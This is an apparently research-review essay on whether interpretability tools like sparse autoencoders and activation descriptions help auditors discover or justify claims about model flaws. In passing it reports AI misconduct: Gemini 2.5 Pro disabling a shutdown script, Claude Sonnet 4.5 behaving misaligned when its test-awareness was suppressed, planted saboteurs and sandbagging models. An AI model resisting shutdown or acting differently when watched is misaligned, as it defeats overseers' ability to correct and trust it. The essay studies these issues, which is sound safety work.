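In one example, Google's Gemma 3 27B explained code containing a function called randomNum(max, min) and gave the wrong range for the function's output in 26 of 30 replies. An investigating agent suspected that the names "max" and "min" caused the error, so it changed them to "a" and "b" without altering the calculation. The error then occurred in only 1 of 30 replies.

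Karvonen and colleagues collected many such experiments automatically and turned them into claims that a particular edit would change a particular behavior. They counted a claim as true if the edit changed the behavior's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and false if it changed it by at most 15. Claude Opus 4.8 then estimated the probability that each claim was true. It was always given the original conversation, and in some conditions it could use one of three interpretability tools up to five times.

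None of the tools helped Opus tell true claims about Gemma 3 27B from false ones. On 1,294 claims, its AUC (the probability of ranking a true claim above a false one) was 0.814 with the conversation alone, 0.812 with an SAE, 0.810 with an activation oracle and 0.808 with an NLA. The tools did not help GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro either, and the NLA reduced Gemini's AUC from 0.793 to 0.654.

The tools did change individual predictions, sometimes for the better. Gemma once recommended building a chatbot with MiniLM, a model that cannot generate text. The NLA's descriptions gave no sign that Gemma represented this limitation, so Opus correctly predicted that Gemma would still recommend MiniLM if told that the chatbot had to reply in natural language.

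In another conversation, Gemma filled in the Twitch channel name "xqc", which it had copied from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The NLA's descriptions mentioned famous streamers. Opus concluded that Gemma had generated the name without copying it, and wrongly predicted that changing the default would make no difference.

Descriptions from the NLA almost always mentioned both the part of the prompt that an edit would change and the behavior in question, but they stated that one caused the other for only 3 of 479 true claims. This counts against using the descriptions to justify causal claims. The experiment is less informative about discovery, because Opus judged hypotheses that the investigating agent had already proposed. The experiment also excluded interventions, which researchers would normally use to follow up a lead.

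Karvonen and colleagues tested discovery separately, using four case studies from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' work on NLAs. They described each behavior, but not its cause, to Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 and asked for five hypotheses. For every behavior, both models included the reported cause among their first three hypotheses in at least 6 of 10 attempts. Opus 4.1 identified the faulty training data behind the Russian replies in its first hypothesis in 9 of 10 attempts, and Opus 4.5 did so in 3.

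These results weaken the case that researchers needed an NLA to think of the explanations. But the comparison may overstate how well guessing works, since the people who described the behaviors already knew the causes. The models may also have learned about one of the four cases, rhyme planning, from their training data. An investigator with several plausible guesses still has to decide which to pursue, and an NLA might help with that even if its leads are not new.

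Karvonen and colleagues expect that a frontier model will rarely need more than 10 to 100 guesses to find an approximately correct explanation for an unexpected behavior. If they are right, interpretability tools would be more useful for choosing among hypotheses than for generating them. They still think tools can help generate hypotheses when auditors are scanning many transcripts or looking for the unknown quirk of a specially trained model.

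### How planted secrets differ from ordinary flaws

NLAs helped agents find a planted objective but did not help Opus explain natural behavior. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that this is because narrow training leaves unusual traces. If researchers train a model to keep a word secret, for example, the word may be active inside the model even when the prompt is unrelated to it. An investigator can find the secret by looking for concepts that seem out of place. The cause of a natural behavior is usually something in the prompt, such as the parameter names in the randomNum example, so it looks normal in the activations.

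Auditing games may therefore overstate how well white-box tools would find flaws that arise in ordinary training. They could also understate it, because researchers often train the target model to resist questioning, while many ordinary flaws may not be concealed. In Sheshadri and colleagues' benchmark, the average success rate across tools ranged from 51.3% on the easiest type of model to 22.2% on the hardest. The researchers do not know which type is most like future frontier models, so neither figure reliably estimates how often an audit would find real flaws.

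Games in which every model has a secret can't measure false alarms either, because an investigator who always reports a problem would never be wrong to suspect one. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, included two harmless models alongside three trained to sabotage Anthropic without hiding it. A person working with an automated agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither harmless model. This result is encouraging, but two harmless models are far too few to establish a false-alarm rate. In a harder game, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, found that training misleading habits into harmless models could cause investigators to flag those models wrongly.

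Planted secrets also limit what the games can show about discovery. The researchers can score an investigation because they know what they put in the model, but they give no credit for other true and important findings, such as an unexpected mechanism for planning rhymes. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their agents may find problems that Llama had before the extra training, which complicates the scoring.

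Karvonen and colleagues can credit findings that nobody planned, because they check each hypothesis by editing the prompt and rerunning the model. Their investigating agent found and explained thousands of unexpected behaviors this way, at roughly $1 to $2 each for the agent's work. It used no white-box tools, which sets a demanding baseline for anyone who wants to show that such tools lead to discoveries.

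## Comparisons on known and unknown concepts

SAEs helped little on average in AuditBench, yet researchers have used them and closely related tools to find unexpected things, such as planned rhymes. To explain this mixed record, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that SAEs do poorly when people specify a concept in advance but are especially good at finding concepts that nobody has specified.

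When the concept is known, it is an input to the task, as when someone asks whether a text mentions dogs or tries to make a model less sycophantic. When the concept is unknown, it is the output, as when a researcher asks what popular news headlines have in common. Peng and colleagues use "unknown" in a modest sense, since a researcher may be very familiar with the concept of surprise without knowing that it predicts clicks on headlines. Informed people might have guessed such a link, so finding it could add very few bits to the surprise score.

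Detecting or steering a named concept mostly needs the reliability required under the justification standard, while searching for an unnamed concept fits the discovery standard.

### What an SAE leaves out

Researchers train an SAE to make this loss as small as possible:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Here x is the original activation, x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction and z is the list of feature strengths. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the feature strengths multiplied by λ, so a larger λ pushes the SAE to use fewer features. Some designs drop this penalty and keep only the K strongest features.

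Peng and colleagues point out that a reconstruction contains less information about a text than the original activation does. The SAE computes z from the activation x alone, so z cannot contain any information about a concept that x lacks.

An SAE can drop a weak concept entirely. Suppose a concept contributes an amount s to the activation, along a direction that no other concept shares. If the SAE gives the feature strength z, the concept adds (s − z)² + λz to the loss. This term is smallest at z = s − λ/2, or at z = 0 if s is less than λ/2. With λ = 1, the SAE records a contribution of 3 as 2.5 and a contribution of 0.4 as 0. A probe trained on the original activation could still use the weaker signal.

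When labelled examples are scarce, a detector might learn the right pattern more easily from a short list of meaningful features than from thousands of raw numbers, so it will not necessarily be worse even though the list contains less information.

### 113 classification tasks

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested that possibility in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline ran on the front page. For each task, they trained five kinds of ordinary classifier on activations from Google's Gemma 2 9B. They also trained classifiers on the 16 or 128 SAE features that differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples.

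To imitate how a practitioner would choose a method, the researchers picked the one that did best on validation data and then scored it on separate test data. They did this with and without the SAE classifiers among the options. When training data were plentiful, an SAE classifier did best on the validation data in 14 of the 113 tasks, but including SAEs slightly lowered the average test score. SAEs brought no meaningful improvement when the researchers cut the training data to as few as two examples or made one answer rare. When they corrupted some of the labels, ordinary logistic regression did better on average.

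SAE classifiers also tended to do worse when the test texts differed from the training texts. One feature detected the English phrase "living room" almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99. On French translations its AUC fell to 0.64 because the feature did not respond to the French phrase. Most people would have expected it to respond, given its label, "mentions of living rooms".

Earlier work at Anthropic had found a small advantage for SAE classifiers that used every token in a text. Kantamneni and colleagues got a similar result at first, with SAEs winning on 19.6% of 60 tasks. The share fell to 8.7% when they also gave the ordinary classifiers a good way to combine tokens. In their forum post about the study, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they describe SAE advantages shrinking like this repeatedly and admit that "we really wanted SAEs to win".

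### Detecting and steering 500 concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models. The concepts came from published labels of SAE features, so each supposedly had its own feature. A language model wrote 144 training examples for each concept. The test texts included deliberately confusing cases, such as a related word used in a different sense.

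For steering, the researchers tried to make the model bring the concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept, followed the instruction and read as fluent text. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, which heavily penalizes an answer that fails on any of them. These are the average results for some of the methods:

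| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, an inexpensive form of fine-tuning | Not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | Not tested |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen using the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

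SAEs were far worse than prompting at steering, but so were the other white-box methods in the table, and SAEs did better than the linear probe. Peng and colleagues say prompting leads because developers train these models to follow instructions, and a request to mention a concept is an instruction.

The detection results suggest that the SAE's main problem here was poor labels on many features, rather than lost information. The features themselves were mostly good enough, since choosing them with the training examples instead of by their labels closed about nine-tenths of the gap between the SAE and the best method. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the poor results partly reflect the limits of automatic labelling.

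Bad labels matter for discovery too, because a label turns a feature into a hypothesis. In the 113-task study, one feature almost perfectly identified examples related to Italy, with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic label was about the names of researchers and scientific authors. Someone reading a list of labels would not have learned that the model had a feature for Italy.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, partly rebut the *AxBench* results. They labelled SAE features by matching them to users' tags on posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. With these labels, SAEs steered the model nearly as well as LoRA, though still not as well as prompting. The comparison somewhat favours SAEs, because Jørgensen and Hansen filtered for features likely to steer well and then kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags, whereas Wu and colleagues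 fixed their concepts in advance. The method also needs a large collection of labelled texts, so it loses the main convenience of SAEs, that nobody has to supply the concepts.

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that SAEs did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in user prompts unlike those in the training data. In response to such results, they announced that the team was giving fundamental SAE research a lower priority for the time being. Some of them also worked on the 113-task study, so the two results are not fully independent.

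### Hypotheses about headlines and human feedback

Peng and colleagues' main evidence for the other half of their argument is a 2025 study by Rajiv Movva and others, who wanted to know which features of a text predict an outcome, such as how many people engage with a headline. Their method has three steps:

1. Train an SAE on text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that each represent a whole text.
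2. Select the SAE features that predict the outcome.
3. Have a language model describe what the texts that activate each selected feature have in common.

Each description becomes a hypothesis, for example that headlines about protests get more engagement. Movva's team compared the method with selecting numbers directly from the embeddings, asking a language model for hypotheses, and using two older techniques based on word patterns. Peng and colleagues report that the SAE produced more statistically significant hypotheses than these alternatives, and that human raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

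This study is better evidence for discovery than a collection of successful cases, because it compares the SAE with other ways of getting ideas and then tests what each produced. However, Movva is also a lead author on the position paper. The study was also about headlines and speeches, and finding what makes people click is quite different from finding a flaw in a model, even if the method is the same.

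A second study by Movva's team is closer to AI safety. It examined human feedback data, which records people's choices between a model's responses and which developers use to train the model. Using an SAE, the team found that people often chose toxic responses and often rejected ones that emphasized environmental sustainability. A developer would want to know this before training on the data, but the correlation does not show that people chose responses because they were toxic. Some may have asked for crude jokes and chosen the response that supplied them.

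### Dataset faults that simple classifiers also found

In their position paper, Peng and colleagues argue that the negative results are limited to tasks with known concepts. This is true of the main benchmarks, but Kantamneni and colleagues also looked at discovery, and their results there fit poorly with that argument.

One of their datasets contained text written by people and by ChatGPT. An SAE feature distinguished the two with an AUC of 0.82, yet it responded mainly to periods and other punctuation. The researchers found that the AI texts were more likely to end with a period and the human ones with a space, so a classifier could do well without learning anything about writing style. Nobody had specified this concept in advance, so it was a discovery in Peng and colleagues' sense. But when the researchers ran an ordinary logistic regression classifier over 2.8 million tokens of other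 text, it was also most active on punctuation, which would have given them the same clue.

The second case was CoLA, a well-known set of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. A feature for ungrammatical text kept responding to sentences labelled "grammatical", and many of those sentences turned out to be ungrammatical. The combined vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels in a sample of 1,000. Logistic regression again revealed the same labelling problem. The SAE feature's one remaining advantage was that it agreed with the language models on mislabelled sentences considerably more often than logistic regression did, perhaps because a single feature has little capacity to fit the errors in its training data.

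In both cases the researchers first noticed the fault by using an SAE, and only later found that a simpler method could have revealed it. The later result weakens the claim that SAEs were necessary, but it doesn't show that anyone would have examined the logistic regression classifier closely enough to notice the fault.

### Which mistakes a check can catch

The position paper's most important argument is that a feature can suggest a useful concept even if it detects that concept poorly. Suppose an SAE feature for protests is active on only 60% of the headlines about protests. A researcher who wants to know what attracts clicks can take the idea of protests from the feature, have a language model mark every headline that mentions a protest, and compare the clicks. The headlines the feature missed don't affect this comparison, because the researcher no longer uses the feature to find them.

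This is a good reason to hold a source of hypotheses to a lower standard of reliability than a detector, but the argument covers only the hypotheses that the tool proposes. If the feature for Italy has a label about scientific authors, the researcher tests a claim about authors and correctly rejects it, but still does not know that the feature is for Italy. If the SAE has no feature for a concept, there is no hypothesis to check.

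The contrast with detection is also less sharp than Peng and colleagues suggest. A company that uses a probe to flag suspicious conversations can have people read the flagged ones before acting on them, which catches the false alarms, but it can't review the conversations that the probe failed to flag. In both uses, then, people can catch false positives by checking what the tool returns, but they miss whatever it leaves out.

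The check also has to be possible. Anyone can count clicks, and a researcher can intervene on a model to test a claim about how it adds numbers. It is much harder to check a claim about a model's motive, such as the suggestion in the NLA's output that Claude Mythos Preview meant to mislead a grader.

### Hypotheses from outputs alone

If later checks make up for an unreliable source, they do so for any source, including one that never looks inside the model. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind, which looks for unintended changes after someone modifies a model, for example by editing what it knows.

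The system gives the original and modified models the same prompts, sorted into groups by topic. For each group, a language model reads about 20 pairs of responses and proposes one hypothesis about how the two models differ. A second language model then receives the hypothesis and unlabeled responses to new prompts, and scores how well each response fits the description of one model or the other. The hypothesis passes if these scores separate the two models better than chance. The system corrects for the number of hypotheses, aiming to keep the false discovery rate at 5%.

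Pope and colleagues first tested the system on differences they had created. They instructed one of two identical models to adopt a persona, with four runs for each of 36 personas. In every run, the system described the persona correctly from at least one group of prompts about something else, and on average it did so from 65% of those groups. This was a fairly easy test, because an instruction to adopt a persona can affect nearly everything a model writes.

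They then examined real modifications. For a version of Llama 3.1 8B further trained on reasoning from the model DeepSeek-R1, an average of 108 hypotheses passed on a set of 135 prompt groups, a survival rate of 80%. For a model with edited knowledge, only 41 passed on the same groups, or 30%. The system was the same, but the second modification was narrower and left fewer differences to find. A survival rate therefore depends on the models examined as well as on the tool, so two tools' rates are comparable only if both examine the same models.

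These results support Peng and colleagues' claim that testing can make up for unreliable hypotheses, since the system discarded 94 of its 135 hypotheses about the edited model. But they also weaken the claim as an argument for SAEs. To show that SAEs are particularly good at discovery, researchers would have to give an SAE and an output-only system the same pair of models and the same budget, then count the distinct findings that hold up. Peng and colleagues do cite a study that used an SAE to compare two sizes of OLMo 2, an open model, and found that the larger was better at using archaic spellings such as "wood" for "would".

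The output-only system can find a change only if one of its prompts brings it out, so a model that misbehaves after a rare trigger would probably look unchanged. A white-box tool might reveal such a trigger, but only if the tool has a feature for it.

### Whether two SAEs find the same features

An SAE begins training with random numbers. If two SAEs with different random starts learn different features from the same activations, some of those features may come from the training process rather than the model. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested for this by training dictionaries of about 12,000 features from three random starts. They used CLIP's activations for images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. In a standard SAE, only about 4,000 features had close matches in the other runs. With a new method that calculates feature strengths separately for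 each input, about 9,000 did.

The new method is slower and was tested only on small models. On the 113 classification tasks, a classifier using the method's single best feature scored about the same as one using the best feature from the leading SAEs. Getting the same features twice evidently does not make them more useful for detecting a concept someone has already named.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) are more optimistic. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, they argue that a model builds its representations from a fixed set of basic features, and that larger SAEs recover more of them, starting with the most common. They trained SAEs of different sizes on two embedding models. About 70% of the features in the 4,096-feature SAEs had a match in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 features. When they trained SAEs on different collections of text, between 26% and 59% of the features matched.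 With principal component analysis, an older way of finding directions in data, at most 15% matched.

Their definition of a match is fairly loose, since it accepts directions up to about 45 degrees apart, although two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would almost never be that close. A more serious problem for auditors is that common features were the most likely to reappear. Auditors are often looking for something rare, and SAEs find rare features least dependably.

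*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested SAEs on artificial activations built from features the researchers had chosen, so the correct answer was known. Three of four leading SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, even though their reconstructions explained about 71% of the variation in the activations. Choi and colleagues found that the result depends heavily on the setup. In their artificial data, one common design recovered the features almost perfectly when there were about 3,000 of them but failed badly when there were 12,000. Nobody knows which setup is most like a real language model.

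Inconsistency between SAE training runs is a much bigger problem for justification than for discovery. A feature that appears in only one run can still suggest a true hypothesis, and training several SAEs may produce more hypotheses. But if the random initialization can determine whether an SAE has a feature for a concept, an auditor who finds no feature for deception has learned very little about whether the model represents deception.

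### Nanda's case for measured usefulness

Researchers have drawn opposite lessons from this record about what to work on. Neel Nanda, who was involved in both the 113-task study and the decision on SAEs, explains in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) why Google DeepMind's team stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team now measures its progress with "proxy tasks", problems on today's models that give objective feedback and resemble those it expects to face with more powerful models.

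According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team spent much of 2024 improving how accurately SAEs reconstruct activations, but nobody could say how much a given improvement mattered. It learned far more by trying SAEs on practical tasks. The team concluded that SAEs are powerful for "unsupervised discovery", but that researchers who already know what they want to study do better by building a dataset for it. Peng and colleagues make nearly the same distinction. The team still thought SAEs were somewhat useful, but not enough to justify the amount of work the field was putting into them.

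The essay recommends trying the simplest method first, whether or not it looks inside the model. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished solving math problems. The researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown mattered more. When they changed the prompt to say that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied. They formed and tested this hypothesis without using a white-box tool.

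A white-box method did help in testing Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had shown no misaligned behavior in a set of safety tests. Anthropic's researchers suspected that the model recognized the tests. When they steered it to suppress that recognition, it showed misaligned behavior about 8% of the time. The best steering direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not improve on it. The researchers already knew which concept they wanted to suppress, so the result also fits Peng and colleagues' division.

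Nanda's approach accommodates both the discovery and justification standards. A proxy task can be to uncover a hidden goal, which tests discovery, or to detect a known behavior, which tests whether people can rely on the tool's output. The approach rules out crediting a tool with either ability just because its output looks insightful or its reconstructions are accurate. Nanda also asks researchers to confirm their findings in terms that don't depend on interpretability. For example, an experiment in which steering a model changes how often it attempts blackmail is stronger evidence than a feature with a plausible label.

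A demand for measurable results could end an investigation before it finds anything. The essay suggests that researchers explore freely for a limited time, ideally about two weeks, and then look for a task that tests what they have learned. It reports that Jack Lindsey, who led the rhyme study, uses such tasks for final validation but is wary of focusing on them earlier. His practice is closer to the discovery standard, which sets no conditions on how people reach a hypothesis. The essay grants that his team can work this way because it is often the first to study a new model's internals.

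### Gao's case for deep understanding

Introducing a 2025 interview with Nanda, Wiblin reported that Nanda thinks the most ambitious vision for the field is "probably dead". Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defends that vision in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao wants to understand neural networks fully, and compares this to using a debugger on a faulty program. A programmer who gets a confusing picture from printing a few values at a time suddenly notices many wrong assumptions when using a debugger.

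Gao also argues that future AI systems will probably be very different from current ones, and that researchers who know why a safety method works have a better chance of predicting when it will stop working. High scores on today's tasks alone don't help them predict this. One reply to the essay adds that training models against a detector's signal may teach them to hide what it is meant to detect, and that deeper understanding might be more robust.

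Gao still wants measurement, but of the explanations themselves. One test is to replace a model's activations with what an explanation predicts they should be, and see whether the model still works. Another is to disable everything outside a proposed circuit and see whether the behavior remains. He reports clear progress on small models. In 2022, researchers explained a simple behavior with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. His team has since explained behaviors of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But they did this by training new models designed to have simple circuits, which is easier than explaining a model that already exists.

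This program is closer than the other to the justification standard. An explanation that accounted for everything a model does in some situation would be a good reason to accept claims about the model in that situation. But Gao says that every existing technique scores "precisely zero" on the strictest tests anyone has devised. His argument therefore supports investing in better tools, but it gives an auditor no reason to trust the output of current ones.

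The debugger comparison, by contrast, is about discovery. A debugger helps a programmer notice mistakes that nobody had thought to look for, and partial understanding of a model can do the same, as it did with the planned rhymes. Another reply to the essay questions whether full understanding is possible at all. To be certain of even one answer about a model, a person would have to show that no hidden structure anywhere in the network undermines it. The reply suggests that if Gao settles for strong but incomplete arguments, it is unclear how his program still differs from the pragmatic one.

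## Whether interpretability can certify that a model is safe

A company with a finished model has to release it or hold it back, and can't wait years for the argument between Nanda and Gao to be settled, as researchers can. Either choice depends on a belief about how dangerous the model is. This is the best argument for the justification standard, because the company can't get that belief from a list of interesting hypotheses, however many of them survive testing.

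Even if auditors confirm and repair three faults, the company doesn't know whether a fourth exists, and finding three might reasonably make it suspect more. A supporter of the discovery standard can answer that the release decision should rest on other evidence, such as behavioral tests. But those tests are weakest when a model behaves well because it suspects it is being tested, which is when people most want to examine its internals.

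In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) argue that whoever approves a release must understand the grounds for it well enough to answer for the decision later. They worry that safety documents no longer show that anyone has this understanding, because companies work under time pressure and AI systems can now write coherent arguments that no person has thought through. An auditor who copies an NLA's fluent account of a model into such a document makes the problem worse unless someone has tested the account.

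### Three requirements for a claim

Lee and colleagues propose three requirements for interpretability claims before anyone uses them to evaluate a model. A claim must be falsifiable, so that some test could prove it wrong. It must be reproducible, so that researchers find the same mechanism in a new run and on unfamiliar texts. It must also be predictive, so that people can use it to predict what the model will do in conditions they haven't tried.

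They tie each requirement to a use. Falsifiable claims help engineers repair a known fault, because an engineer who suspects a feature can change it and see whether the fault disappears. Reproducible claims help people catch a model that gives right answers for bad reasons. For example, some models could judge whether one sentence follows from another after seeing only one of them. A later study found that models trained on both sentences don't necessarily use that shortcut, which test scores alone could not have shown. Predictive claims could expose unnoticed faults. If a translation model's features for gender and profession were entangled, researchers might predict its mistakes about female doctors before seeing any.

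Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods:

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Models that predict through concepts named by experts | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention maps | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

The ratings are judgments about earlier research, so another group might fill in some cells differently. The first column is the main one that matters for judging tools by what they help discover, because a hypothesis that no test could refute is useless to an investigator.

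Even a claim that met all three requirements would usually describe only one mechanism, while the claim that a model is safe concerns everything the model might do.

### A scan that finds most problems

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes a "brain scan" for AI that would probably find a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power and weaknesses against jailbreaks. Anthropic's goal, he writes, is that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He bets strongly that a dependable diagnostic tool will exist within five to ten years, but worries that very powerful AI will arrive first.

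How much a company could conclude from a clean scan depends on what "most" means. If p is the chance of a dangerous hidden flaw before the scan, s is the scan's sensitivity and there are no false alarms, the chance of a flaw after a clean result is:

p(1 − s) / (1 − ps)

Suppose 100 of 1,000 models have such a flaw. A scan with 60% sensitivity catches 60 of them and passes the other 40 along with the 900 sound models, so the chance that a model with a clean result is flawed is 40 in 940, or about 4.3%. With 99% sensitivity, the scan would pass only one flawed model, and the chance would be 1 in 901, or about 0.1%.

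Whether 4.3% is acceptable depends on the stakes. If releasing a flawed model would do 200 times as much harm as holding back a sound one, the company should release only when the chance of a flaw is below about 0.5%. To lower the chance from 10% to that level, the scan would need a sensitivity of about 95.5%, so a scan that detects most problems could still fall far short.

Amodei may have meant something stronger, such as near-certain detection of most kinds of problem. Even then, the company would need to know how likely the model was to have a problem of another kind.

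### Why silence is hard to check

Planting flaws is the obvious way to measure sensitivity, but it takes many trials to show that sensitivity is high. If a scan found six planted flaws out of six, researchers could be 95% confident that it catches more than 60% of flaws like those. To be equally confident that it catches more than 99%, they would need it to find all 299 of 299 planted flaws. AuditBench, a large collection by the standards of this research, has 56 models.

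Researchers also can't plant kinds of flaw they haven't thought of. Suppose a scan catches 99% of flaws of the kinds they have thought of but only 20% of the rest, and the rest make up half of all real flaws. The scan's true sensitivity is then about 60%, although researchers would measure 99% in every test. The company would believe that a clean result left a 0.1% chance of a flaw when the chance was 4.3%. This is the problem of unconceived alternatives again, and more trials with familiar flaws don't solve it.

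A positive finding is much easier to check than a clean result. When an NLA's descriptions led Anthropic's researchers to suspect badly translated training data, they could look for the data. If a tool suggests that a model favors one company's products, an auditor can ask the model for recommendations. A clean result gives the auditor no document to look for, feature to suppress or particular prompt to try. The auditor can test the tool again on planted flaws, but this provides evidence about the tool, which applies to the new model only if any flaws it has are similar to the planted ones.

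A clean result can also depend on how a prompt is worded. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, give the example of a request about cultivating a pathogen. At first the most active features concerned pathogens, and an auditor reading them would have blocked the request. After a slight rewording, the most active features concerned workplace culture, and the auditor would have let it through.

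Ladner and Althoff tested SAEs and transcoders (similar networks that imitate an MLP layer) on five small open models. They compared the 20 most active features before and after rewording a sentence. With GPT-2's SAE, replacing one word with a synonym left roughly 11 of the 20 in place on average, and paraphrasing the whole sentence left about five. The SAE for Gemma 2 2B was more stable, keeping about 18 after a synonym replacement and 14 after a paraphrase.

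Some of this instability comes from the models. GPT-2 predicted a different next token after 21% of the one-word changes, so a faithful tool should show some difference. But an auditor who sees only the features can't tell whether a difference reflects a change in the model's computation or an error in the tool.

### Nanda's doubts about detecting deception

Many people still trust interpretability more than behavioral tests for finding deception. A deceptive AI could tell its testers whatever they wanted to hear, but faking its internal states seems much harder. Amodei compares relying on behavior to asking people whether they are terrorists.

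Neel Nanda used to accept this argument but later rejected it. In 2025, according to Wiblin, he no longer saw a path to deeply and reliably understanding what AIs are thinking. Nanda objects that the argument holds behavioral tests to a stricter standard than interpretability. Current tools miss features and reconstruct activations with errors. Researchers have no independent record of what a large model is computing, so they can't be sure when an explanation is right. Models also seem to contain a long tail of messy rules of thumb, and a capable one might learn to arrange its computations so that a particular tool can't read them.

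Nanda argues that nobody knows how to prove that a model lacks a particular mechanism. People might need to understand 90% of a model, or 99.99%, before they could say that it had no mechanism for deception. He is more hopeful about using interpretability to show that a model is misaligned, but thinks that failing to find misalignment is little evidence that the model is safe.

He is talking about very high reliability, perhaps a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe, and mainly about AI systems far more capable than people. He also calls his forecast uncertain, partly because large numbers of AIs doing research might find methods that people haven't.

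One reply is that people who understood 99.9% of a model could build a new model from the parts they understood and run that instead, which would leave out any deceptive mechanism hidden in the rest without their having to find it. The idea is sound in principle, but critics estimate that even the better explanations so far account for perhaps 20% to 50% of the small parts of models they describe. A reconstruction made from labelled features could also carry over information missing from the labels.

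Another reply is to ask the easier question of whether deception is becoming more or less common from one generation of models to the next. A directional measure, like the one for models' unspoken suspicion that they are being tested, might be enough to answer it. However, the measure would also fall if newer models became harder for the tool to read.

Nanda's preferred alternatives have weaknesses too. He puts considerable hope in monitoring models' written reasoning, but others reply that future models may reason largely in a form people can't read. That would make interpretability more valuable, but it wouldn't make it more reliable.

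### What researchers have proved so far

For very small models, researchers have a rigorous way to measure how much an explanation covers. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used explanations to prove minimum levels of accuracy. They trained 151 transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The models were right 99.92% of the time on average.

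The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the next lower integer, then copies what it attends to. Given 5, 17, 40 and 41, it puts about 77% of its weight on 41 and nearly all the rest on 40, so the model answers 41.

The most direct proof of a model's accuracy ignores this explanation and runs the model on all 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million of them. A shorter proof uses the explanation to cover many inputs at once. Wherever the explanation says nothing, the proof has to assume the worst, so the guaranteed accuracy is lower than the real accuracy. Three of the 102 strategies they tried show the trade:

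| Use of the explanation | Guaranteed accuracy | Approximate number of arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| None, every input checked | 99.9% | 140 trillion |
| Partial | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Full | 70.2% | 2 million |

Using part of the explanation made the proof about four million times shorter and lowered the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. Shortening the proof by another factor of 16 lowered the guaranteed accuracy by 25 points. Among proofs of the same length, Gross and colleagues got tighter guarantees on models that matched the explanation more closely, so the tightness of the guarantee also measures how good the explanation is.

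Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that the method can evaluate causal explanations that researchers found in other ways. Researchers could therefore get an explanation from an unreliable tool and justify it with a proof. Gross and colleagues acknowledge that the proofs themselves produced no qualitatively new insights.

The main obstacle to proving guarantees about larger models is what Gross and colleagues call structureless noise, the small leftover parts of a computation that have no known pattern. In practice these errors mostly don't add up, but a proof has to allow for the possibility that they do unless someone can explain why they don't. When the researchers simplified several of the model's matrices separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless.

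*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes a way to avoid writing each proof by hand. It starts from a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that uses one set of features to describe many layers. The proof then bounds the error layer by layer:

εₗ ≤ Kₗ · εₗ₋₁ + tₗ

Here εₗ is the largest possible error after layer l, Kₗ is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify an existing error, and tₗ is the new error the layer adds. If every layer can double an error and adds 0.01 of its own, the bound after 12 layers is about 41, or 4,095 times what each layer adds. Current crosscoders give meaningful bounds for individual MLP layers but not for a whole model, even for the 33-million-parameter model used in the main experiments.

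Training can reduce part of this error. In one layer, keeping only a standard crosscoder's strongest feature at each neuron preserved about 10% of the performance that its full set of features recovered. Training the crosscoder with a penalty on interactions between features raised this to about 60%.

Other researchers have proved results that hold for a small region of inputs. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends a finding about one input to a bounded range of numerical changes to that input, in artificial transformers of up to four layers. It doesn't cover replacing one token with another, so it doesn't address the synonym problem. Ladner and Althoff do cover synonyms, one layer at a time. By retraining GPT-2's SAE, they cut the largest error they could not rule out by about 90% at one layer. Even so, only two or three of the 20 most active features were guaranteed to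 survive rewording.

A proof also needs an exact statement of what to prove. Such a statement is easy to write for a task like naming the largest of four numbers. It is harder to write for a property like not deceiving people, and better proof methods alone would not provide it.

### Certifying repairs on a limited set of inputs

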